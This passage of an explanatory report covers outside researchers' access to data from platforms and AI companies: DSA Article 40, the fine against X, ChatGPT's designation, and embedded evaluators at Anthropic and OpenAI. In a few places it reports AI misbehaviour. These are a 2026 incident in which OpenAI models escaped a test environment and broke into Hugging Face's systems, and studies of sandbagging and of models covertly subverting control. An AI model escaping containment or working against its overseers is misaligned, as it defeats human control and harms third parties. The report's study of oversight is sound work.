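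Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's outside observer, considered the work rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. The academics relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data the company had, which limited the questions they could think to ask.

One of the experiments gave some users a chronological feed instead of Facebook's algorithmically ranked one for three months, and their political attitudes hardly changed. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues reported in *Science* that Facebook had altered the algorithm during the experiment, as part of emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The comparison group had therefore not been using Facebook's ordinary feed.

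That matters because an experiment of this kind measures only the difference between two feeds. For example, untrustworthy news might make up 10% of the ordinary ranked feed, 8% of a chronological feed and 7% of the ranked feed under emergency measures. Switching to chronological order would then cut untrustworthy news by two percentage points if the comparison is with the ordinary feed, but raise it by one if the comparison is with the emergency feed.

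Facebook had publicly announced some temporary limits on election content in November 2020, but a reader of the 2023 paper would naturally have taken the result as a finding about Facebook's normal algorithm. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* cites the collaboration as an example of undisclosed changes that can bias research done through a platform.

None of the safeguards could have prevented this, because none of them stops the system under study from changing. Registered hypotheses and unpaid academics protect against researchers who bend their results, and giving the academics final say over the text keeps the company from editing them. An academic studying a hosted AI model under equally good terms would have the same problem if the vendor updated the model halfway through the study.

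### Access that ended, and access with gaps

For years Twitter let academics collect posts through its API for free. After Elon Musk bought the company, it ended free access in the first half of 2023, shortly before changing its name to X. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the access X later gave researchers was equivalent to a commercial tier costing $5,000 a month or more.

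The change also damaged finished studies. Twitter's rules had generally let researchers share the identification numbers of posts but not large collections of the posts themselves, so anyone checking a study had to download the text again through the API. When free downloads stopped, the published lists of numbers lost most of their value. Researchers who used Ember have the reverse problem, since the files are still public but the paper doesn't give the feature numbers.

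Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that tracked how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, keeps most analysis inside a secure workspace. As with the "de facto" white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe for AI models, researchers cannot take the underlying data away, so anyone who wants to check their results also needs Meta's approval.

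TikTok opened a research API to European academics in 2023. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes it as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". In 2025, Entrena-Serrano and colleagues tested it with videos from viewing histories that users had donated. For no apparent reason, the API returned no data for about one in eight of these videos, including advertisements and some of TikTok's official videos.

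Without the donated records, a video missing from the API would have looked the same as a video that never existed. Such gaps probably wouldn't invalidate a finding that TikTok had many political videos, but they might be the only reason a study found no undeclared political advertising.

The most worrying case, reported by Reuters in 2025, concerns Meta's Ad Library, a searchable archive that lets outsiders see who is advertising what. According to Reuters, Meta learned which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were using to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what came up. As Godinot and colleagues describe it, Meta avoided both a crackdown and the cost of systematically verifying its advertisers.

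Every result the regulators saw was genuine. Scam ads became rarer in their searches because Meta had removed those particular ads from its platforms, which is good in itself. But the regulators would have been wrong to treat their searches as a sample of all advertising. The searches would have been a better guide to what ordinary users were seeing if the regulators had changed the search terms at random or used one of the protocols that hide an auditor's queries.

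Regulators can also use evidence that a company does not arrange for them. In December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users in the EU from scam advertisements. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the evidence, which included internal responses, complaints from three national regulators and material from outside the company.

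### A legal right to platform data

All of these arrangements depended on the company's goodwill. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaces some of that goodwill with a duty. Its Article 40 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks". These include threats to elections, public health, fundamental rights and children. The article creates two separate rights:

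| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who assesses the researcher | The platform | A national regulator |
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Not required | Required |
| Location in the EU | Not required | Not required |
| Typical material | Posts that anyone can see | Internal records, such as reports from users |

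Only people who use the second right are "vetted researchers". They have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, explain why they need the specific data they request, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The last condition is unusual, since companies that grant access by private contract more often restrict publication than require it.

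A delegated act, which is a set of detailed rules under the main law, governs the procedure. The Commission adopted it in July 2025, according to an FAQ from the European Commission (2025). A request then goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each EU country appoints. This can be the coordinator in the researcher's own country or the one where the platform has its European base.
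2. The researcher's own coordinator can give an opinion, but the one in the platform's country decides.
3. If it approves, the deciding coordinator orders the platform to provide the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the order. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
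5. The coordinator rules on the objection.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases because so many technology companies have their European base in Ireland. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) lists it as the deciding coordinator for 15 of the 25 services then covered.

The important change from Social Science One, in steps 3 to 5, is that a platform can object to a request but cannot reject it on its own authority. The platform still prepares the data, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the data are complete. If Facebook had supplied its 2020 dataset under Article 40, someone would still have had to notice that half of US users were missing.

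The law also leaves "data" undefined. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by reading the word to mean anonymised, aggregated numbers in datasets they have already defined. A researcher who wants internal guidelines for moderators, or the results of a company's own experiments, may first have to argue that these are data.

### The fine against X

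The Commission enforces Article 40, and in December 2025 X became the first company it fined. The fine was €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing access to public data. Marsh and Seiling base their account of the decision on a partly redacted copy published by a US House committee. Both have a stake in the subject, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group whose request for data X had refused, and Seiling coordinates a project that tracks researchers' requests. But many of the facts they report come from X's internal documents.

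For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing requests and did not approve any. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7%. X told the Commission that three employees worked on the requests part-time. It would ask an applicant for more information on one point and then reject the application on another. X sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but expected their replies within two weeks.

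X also read the law narrowly. It turned away researchers outside the EU and argued that a project had to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. A study of election interference in several countries would fail that standard, even if some of them were EU members. The Commission rejected this reading and accepted that research could look at users' behaviour as well as the platform's design, and could cover other regions where that helped explain risks in the EU.

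The Commission's most useful ruling for researchers concerned scraping, the automated collection of public pages without using a company's API. X's terms of service prohibited scraping. The Commission found that applying this ban to eligible researchers directly contradicts Article 40(12), and that they don't have to ask permission first. X can still block a scraper it doesn't recognise, and the researcher must then prove eligibility to regain access.

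Scraping lets researchers check an official API against the public website. If a company's API omits one video in eight, a scraper can find the missing ones. But scraping works only for material on public pages, so it can't be used to check non-public data under Article 40(4).

Platforms reject researchers' requests for public data at very different rates. In notes on a conference talk, Bruns cites a tracker showing that X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. A high approval rate does not mean the data is good, since TikTok's API has unexplained gaps.

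In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, saying both had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. Meta has since made binding commitments on a different part of the case. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA* (30 November 2026) covers how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, and does not mention research access. An earlier update, the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), noted that the Commission had accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

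### The first requests for internal data

Goanta and Iamnitchi have published the most detailed account of a request under Article 40(4). The two researchers and a colleague, based at two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not supply reliably, and for internal material such as posts that users had reported and the company's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

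The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026. It failed on five of seven criteria:

- proof that the applicants qualified as vetted researchers
- evidence of independence from commercial interests
- security and confidentiality arrangements
- justification for the data and the time periods
- an explanation of what they would publish, given the privacy risks

The first of these was mostly a paperwork problem. The applicants only needed to prove that they worked at a university, but they submitted documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not use officially. They had applied to the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch law to govern the request. Their security plans followed the standards that had won them research grants before. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame for the outcome. They now advise treating a request as a legal filing by a university, prepared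 with its lawyers and security staff.

The fourth ground points to a harder problem, which is that researchers have to justify a request for specific data without having seen what the company holds. To help, the DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants, judged these catalogues still "highly superficial". Wagner had seen researchers depend on company staff in the same way in the 2020 election project. An Ember user who searched a moderated list of features was in a similar position.

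By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, though some concerned AI features. A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. Weller said the same on 16 September, almost eleven months after the portal opened.

AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests, for data on how Google's AI-written search summaries affect traffic to news sites. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a request, and Weller's statement suggests that the group was still waiting, though some commentary has described it as already using vetted access.

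Regulators, universities and platforms were all learning the rules in the system's first year, so it would be unfair to judge the system by that year. But preparing an application is expensive. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes a circular problem in which researchers need data access to get grants and need funding to pursue access. Younger researchers and poorer universities suffer most from it.

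Even after approval, the coordinator monitors whether researchers keep to the terms and can withdraw access at any time, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the Irish law firm Matheson. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to stop researchers from showing the data to anyone outside the team. Peer reviewers would then have to accept the numbers on trust, as they do with a private collaboration. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that journals may need new forms of review for such work.

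### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

These rules now apply to one AI chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The DSA has no category for chatbots, so the Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's ability to search the web.

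Designating ChatGPT as a search engine may limit what researchers can ask for. Stan (2026) says in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the question more open. ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. The law requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as one. They also think a risk assessment should cover how the underlying model is trained and how it selects sources.

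OpenAI's European company is Irish, so the Irish regulator would presumably decide requests for non-public data. It took about 80 working days in the TikTok case, the period the delegated act allows. A researcher who submitted a complete application at the start of January 2027 could therefore expect a decision around the end of April, and OpenAI could still object after that.

A request for records of which websites ChatGPT cites in answers about an election would fit the law well. A request for the model's activations would be much harder to win, for three reasons that follow from the rules above:

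- The researcher would have to show that activations help to explain a systemic risk, when most studies of such risks concern what users see.
- Models compute activations and normally discard them. OpenAI could object that it does not have the data, and nobody has yet decided whether the law can require a company to compute something new.
- OpenAI would very likely claim that internals are trade secrets, and with more justification than a platform has for withholding public posts.

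Neither the designation nor the decision against X settles whether the right to public data covers ChatGPT's replies. A post on X exists before a researcher collects it, but ChatGPT writes a reply only when somebody asks. If replies count as data that is publicly accessible in the interface, the Commission's reasoning about scraping might protect researchers who send ChatGPT thousands of automated questions. If they don't, OpenAI's terms of service would still govern that kind of research.

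The designation applies to ChatGPT only, so it gives nobody a right to data about Claude.

### Where AI models differ

Social media data records what people did, often in private. Much of the vetting for access, including the security standards, data protection assessments and limits on sharing, exists to protect those people. Most of that reasoning does not apply to a model's activations on prompts that a researcher wrote. To justify equally tight control over internals, an AI company needs a different argument, such as the risk that outsiders could reconstruct the weights. The privacy reasoning does apply to logs of users' conversations with a chatbot, which can be more revealing than anything people post on Facebook.

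A record of past behaviour is also fixed. Nobody can rerun the autumn of 2020 with Facebook's ordinary algorithm, so if the emergency measures distorted the experiment, its question about that election will remain unanswered. With an AI model, a researcher who suspects a similar fault can send the same prompts again, change one thing and compare the results. They don't need the vendor to assign users to groups, as Facebook had to. They can do this only while the vendor keeps serving that version of the model.

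Social media has no real counterpart to released model weights. Meta could publish Llama 3.3 70B because a copy of the model works as well as the original, but it could not publish Facebook in the same way, because Facebook's value to researchers lies in the private activity of billions of people, which changes daily. Even with a perfect copy of the ranking algorithm, researchers could learn little about its effects without those people. Researchers studying AI models can use open-weight models when they want findings that don't depend on a company's continued permission.

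Outside researchers have fewer ways to check data about closed models than data about social media. Giglietto could check Facebook's dataset against a public report, TikTok users could donate their viewing histories, and researchers can scrape the same pages that everyone else sees. Users of Claude or ChatGPT can donate their conversations, which researchers could use to check whether the company's API gives typical replies. But users never see activations, so they have no data to donate that would reveal a false feature value.

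## The terms on which AI companies admit outside researchers

Users cannot donate a closed model's activations, so an outsider who wants to study them needs an agreement with the company. The agreement usually sets in advance what the outsider may examine and publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and several evaluators published the main terms of such agreements.

### Rules on access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code also calls for these evaluators to have "appropriate" access to the model, information about it, and enough time, for which Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as a guide.

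Evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had under a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run prepared tests but has little time to investigate a strange result or fix a broken test.

The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access in practical terms. It can mean best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" processes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, which they believe correspond to those three standards:

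| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Large jumps in ability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the evaluation | More innovative |

AL1 is enough to find some dangerous abilities and give basic assurance. AL2 adds access to some model internals and allows more targeted tests. AL3 also lets evaluators retrain the model, which was the method that worked best in the sandbagging game. The information given to evaluators can include details of the training data, the safety measures and the company's own test results.

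Reading features and steering both require at least AL2, so by Charnock and colleagues' account, a company could follow best practice without allowing either. They expect the standards to change over time.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, a narrower task than looking for unknown faults in a model.

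Neither set of rules gives a university group the right to request a model's activations. Under both, the company appoints the evaluator, whereas the Digital Services Act at least lets a researcher propose a question to a regulator.

### Researchers without an agreement

Most outside researchers study closed models through ordinary accounts. If a safety test breaks the terms of service, the company may close the account or take legal action, even if the researcher was trying to expose a danger.

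Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing. Both governments and developers could provide them. Researchers would have to follow established practices to qualify, and the rules would have to ensure that someone is still liable for harm.

A safe harbour would help someone who tests a public chatbot for dangerous advice, but it wouldn't give them access to the model's internals. If the safe harbour promised only that the company wouldn't sue, the company could still close a researcher's account halfway through a study of a closed model, and the researcher could be unable to collect the rest of the data.

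### How evaluators moved inside

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before then. The risk also depends on the company's own controls as well as on the model. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

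An embedded evaluator works inside the company with some of the access its staff have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice at AI companies to March 2026, when a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks examining systems at Anthropic. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

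In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" as well.

### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

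Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

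METR's earlier terms were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Readers know only from METR that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour. The next table compares the terms for two of these assessors with METR's terms at Anthropic.

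| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to that of internal risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and raw reasoning |
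| Limits on publication | Redaction of non-public information | Redaction of confidential information, and a rule on staff conversations | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | Effects of redactions and of refusals to confirm facts | Refused requests, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

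Each assessor agrees on an area with OpenAI and can make some choices within it. For example, METR's first assessment at OpenAI is limited to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, but METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. METR can therefore find an unexpected fault in that run, but cannot check whether other runs have the same fault.

In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on each request the evaluators make for more access during the pilot. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

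The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction because Transluce will test at least one such model, and the Hugging Face incident showed that models can do damage during internal testing. If a public report mentions no problems with internal-only models, readers can't conclude that Transluce found none. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the management team will see them.

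### What staff tell an evaluator

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI and plans two reports. One will cover whether training rewards models for subverting human control, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and how easily such subversion could be detected. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, including a rule about what OpenAI employees tell Apollo's team.

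Suppose an engineer mentions that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or if Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from training records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule is reasonable because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. But a company can use the rule to shape a report without saying anything false, by attesting to the facts that make it look good and declining to attest to the rest. Even an attested fact rests on the company's word, although a formal statement is more embarrassing to retract than a casual remark. Apollo's main protection against selective attestation is its right to disclose refusals. A refusal doesn't show that the engineer was right, because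 OpenAI might also decline to confirm something false or confidential.

The engineer may never speak to Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors can talk to. If any other employee approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees who think their managers are ignoring a danger will probably be the least willing to talk on those terms.

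### Goodfire's work on model internals

Of the four assessors, Goodfire has the role most directly concerned with model internals. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to analyse OpenAI's models, monitor training runs and help find the causes of faults. Unlike Ember's users, they will control their inspection tools.

OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which fairly describes its main purpose. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, and Goodfire's publications may help other researchers. But unless OpenAI releases the weights, outsiders won't be able to recompute the results as they can with Llama 3.3 70B.

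Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The account does not come from an announcement by either company, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. If the report is right, Goodfire turned down a large sum to remain independent, but the possibility of a future sale would also give its owners a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

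### The minimum conditions and the critics

On 18 September, before either company had announced its agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
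2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their evidence, methods and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Companies can redact only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
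5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one-on-one.

OpenAI's programme does well on the second condition, with four organisations working on different problems. It clearly fails the fifth, since Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The published terms also set no end date for the ban on results about internal-only models, which is hard to reconcile with the third condition's time limit.

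Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because staff can tell evaluators what they have missed. Without interviews, evaluators can request only the documents they already know about, much like the academics in the 2020 Facebook election study.

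OpenAI's spokesperson replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

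The industry has no agreed standard, though the Forum had proposed one two months earlier. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is a welcome voluntary step with credible partners but falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo called its agreement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, seven weeks after arguing that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

### What happens after an unwelcome finding

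OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers. But when the finding concerns a model's behaviour, the company may replace the faulty version before anyone outside knows to test it.

Transluce can take disputes over redactions or access to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues go further, recommending that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and that the company name a senior employee who is accountable for the response. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepts and report its progress. They also recommend that serious unresolved concerns go to the board, and eventually to a government body if other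 channels fail.

These procedures work only while the company hosts the evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot expel its government supervisor. The same objection applies to every voluntary agreement. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the findings, even if nobody at the company makes a threat.

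### Evaluators' conflicts of interest

Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a great deal. It has only about 35 employees, which Gyges considers far too few to oversee a company with thousands.

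The argument about METR's funding is less direct. METR grew out of a research centre funded by what is now Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. METR has since received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving also funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits this cannot be proved.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. For an organisation of METR's size, this should reduce its dependence on any single grant. Whether it also addresses Gyges's objection depends on how many of the donors hold stakes in AI companies.

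Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's free access to models may count as operational dependence, although an evaluator can hardly test Claude without using it. Apollo has a different kind of tie, since it has published research with OpenAI on methods for preventing models from scheming.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's published protocols include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

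Some of METR's published work is evidence against the charge that it simply endorses Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published this substantial disagreement within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

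### Reading a redacted report

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to the study, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and Anthropic's reason for them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

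The earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues had weaker terms and no redactions. It also relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw extensive private data. An evaluator with deeper access sees more confidential information, so the company has more to redact. The amount of redacted text is therefore a poor guide to the evaluator's independence.

METR had already used a better way to judge redactions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators considered four things:

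- how much the company removed, and of what kind
- whether its stated reasons fit what it removed
- whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's
- whether the missing material mattered to the evaluators' disagreements with the report

That time, METR judged the redactions fairly small and reasonable. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text, so readers knew that nothing else had been removed. The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how much more computing went into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. At METR's request, Anthropic added a note describing what it had shared on these points.

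The November 2026 assessment looks much worse on the first and last of these tests, because most of the best evidence is missing. An outsider can't judge the third without seeing the redacted passages. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert who saw the same evidence might therefore reach a different conclusion.

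A public report can also hide a company's doubts. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

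"Less than 2" could describe 1.2 as well as 1.97, and readers would draw very different conclusions from those two numbers. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Readers learned about the difference only because an outsider had seen both versions and could publish the comparison.

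If the evidence is missing, readers have to decide how far to trust the verdict. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has crossed a risk threshold. After the evaluator's verdict, the chance becomes

$$P(\text{crossed} \mid \text{verdict}) = \frac{0.2\,a}{0.2\,a + 0.8\,b}$$

where *a* is the probability of that verdict if the company has crossed the threshold, and *b* is its probability if the company hasn't. The next table uses invented figures for two evaluators, one of whom is reluctant to criticise the company.

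| | Strict evaluator | Reluctant evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a crossing when there is one | 70% | 40% |
| Reports a crossing when there is none | 10% | 2% |
| Reader's estimate after "not crossed" | 8% | 13% |
| Reader's estimate after "crossed" | 64% | 83% |

If Gyges is right about METR's ties to Anthropic, METR would be reluctant to criticise the company. Its view that the risks were low would then deserve less weight, and its view that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold would deserve more.

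When evidence is public, readers can examine it themselves instead of guessing how strict the evaluator is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is especially important while the science of AI risk is so young. Companies do not yet make standardised claims for auditors to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Readers learn little about the reasons for an evaluator's verdict that a model's risk is low, because the evaluator has no equivalent of the published rules that make an accountant's brief statement useful.

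Redaction may be an even bigger problem for findings about internals. To repeat a steering experiment, others need details such as which layer was steered and how strongly, and a company could classify these as confidential. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that both access and repeatable tests matter, EconoTimes reported.

Evaluators can sometimes make part of a finding about a model's internals repeatable without revealing those internals. For example, an embedded researcher might find a feature that activates before a model invents a citation. If the researcher publishes the prompts that trigger the behaviour, anyone with ordinary access to the model can check whether it invents citations on those prompts. They would still have to take the researcher's word that the feature was involved.

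## Technical ways to check a vendor's answers

Readers can check a researcher's claim about a feature in an open-weight model by rerunning the calculation behind it. For a closed model, they need evidence from somebody who holds the weights, from the chip that ran the model, or from a cryptographic proof. All three require the vendor's cooperation, unlike tests that use only the returned text.

### Shared infrastructure for open-weight models

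The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free US service that runs large open-weight models for researchers. Like Ember, it spares them the cost of the hardware, but they write the code that reads and changes the activations themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how an experiment runs:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that reads or changes activations at chosen points in the model.
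2. NNsight, a free software library, turns the code into a list of operations and the places where they attach to the model.
3. NDIF's server inserts those operations into a run of a model it has already loaded and shares among many users.
4. The server returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

One example sets three numbered neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The code specifies the model, layer, neurons and value. Anyone whose machine has enough memory can run the same experiment locally by changing one setting. A steering study written this way would record the feature numbers and how much each feature was changed, which are both missing from the Ember study of consciousness claims.

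In tests on models with up to 66 billion parameters, sending the work to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, and remote runs were faster than local ones from about 3 billion parameters. The service could therefore help researchers study more capable models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, even though much better open-weight models were available.

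Users still rely on NDIF to run the named model and apply their code correctly, but a reader who doubts a result can rerun the experiment elsewhere. NDIF's server software is public too, so another institution could host a copy if the service closed. NDIF says its publicly funded hardware is open only to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator.

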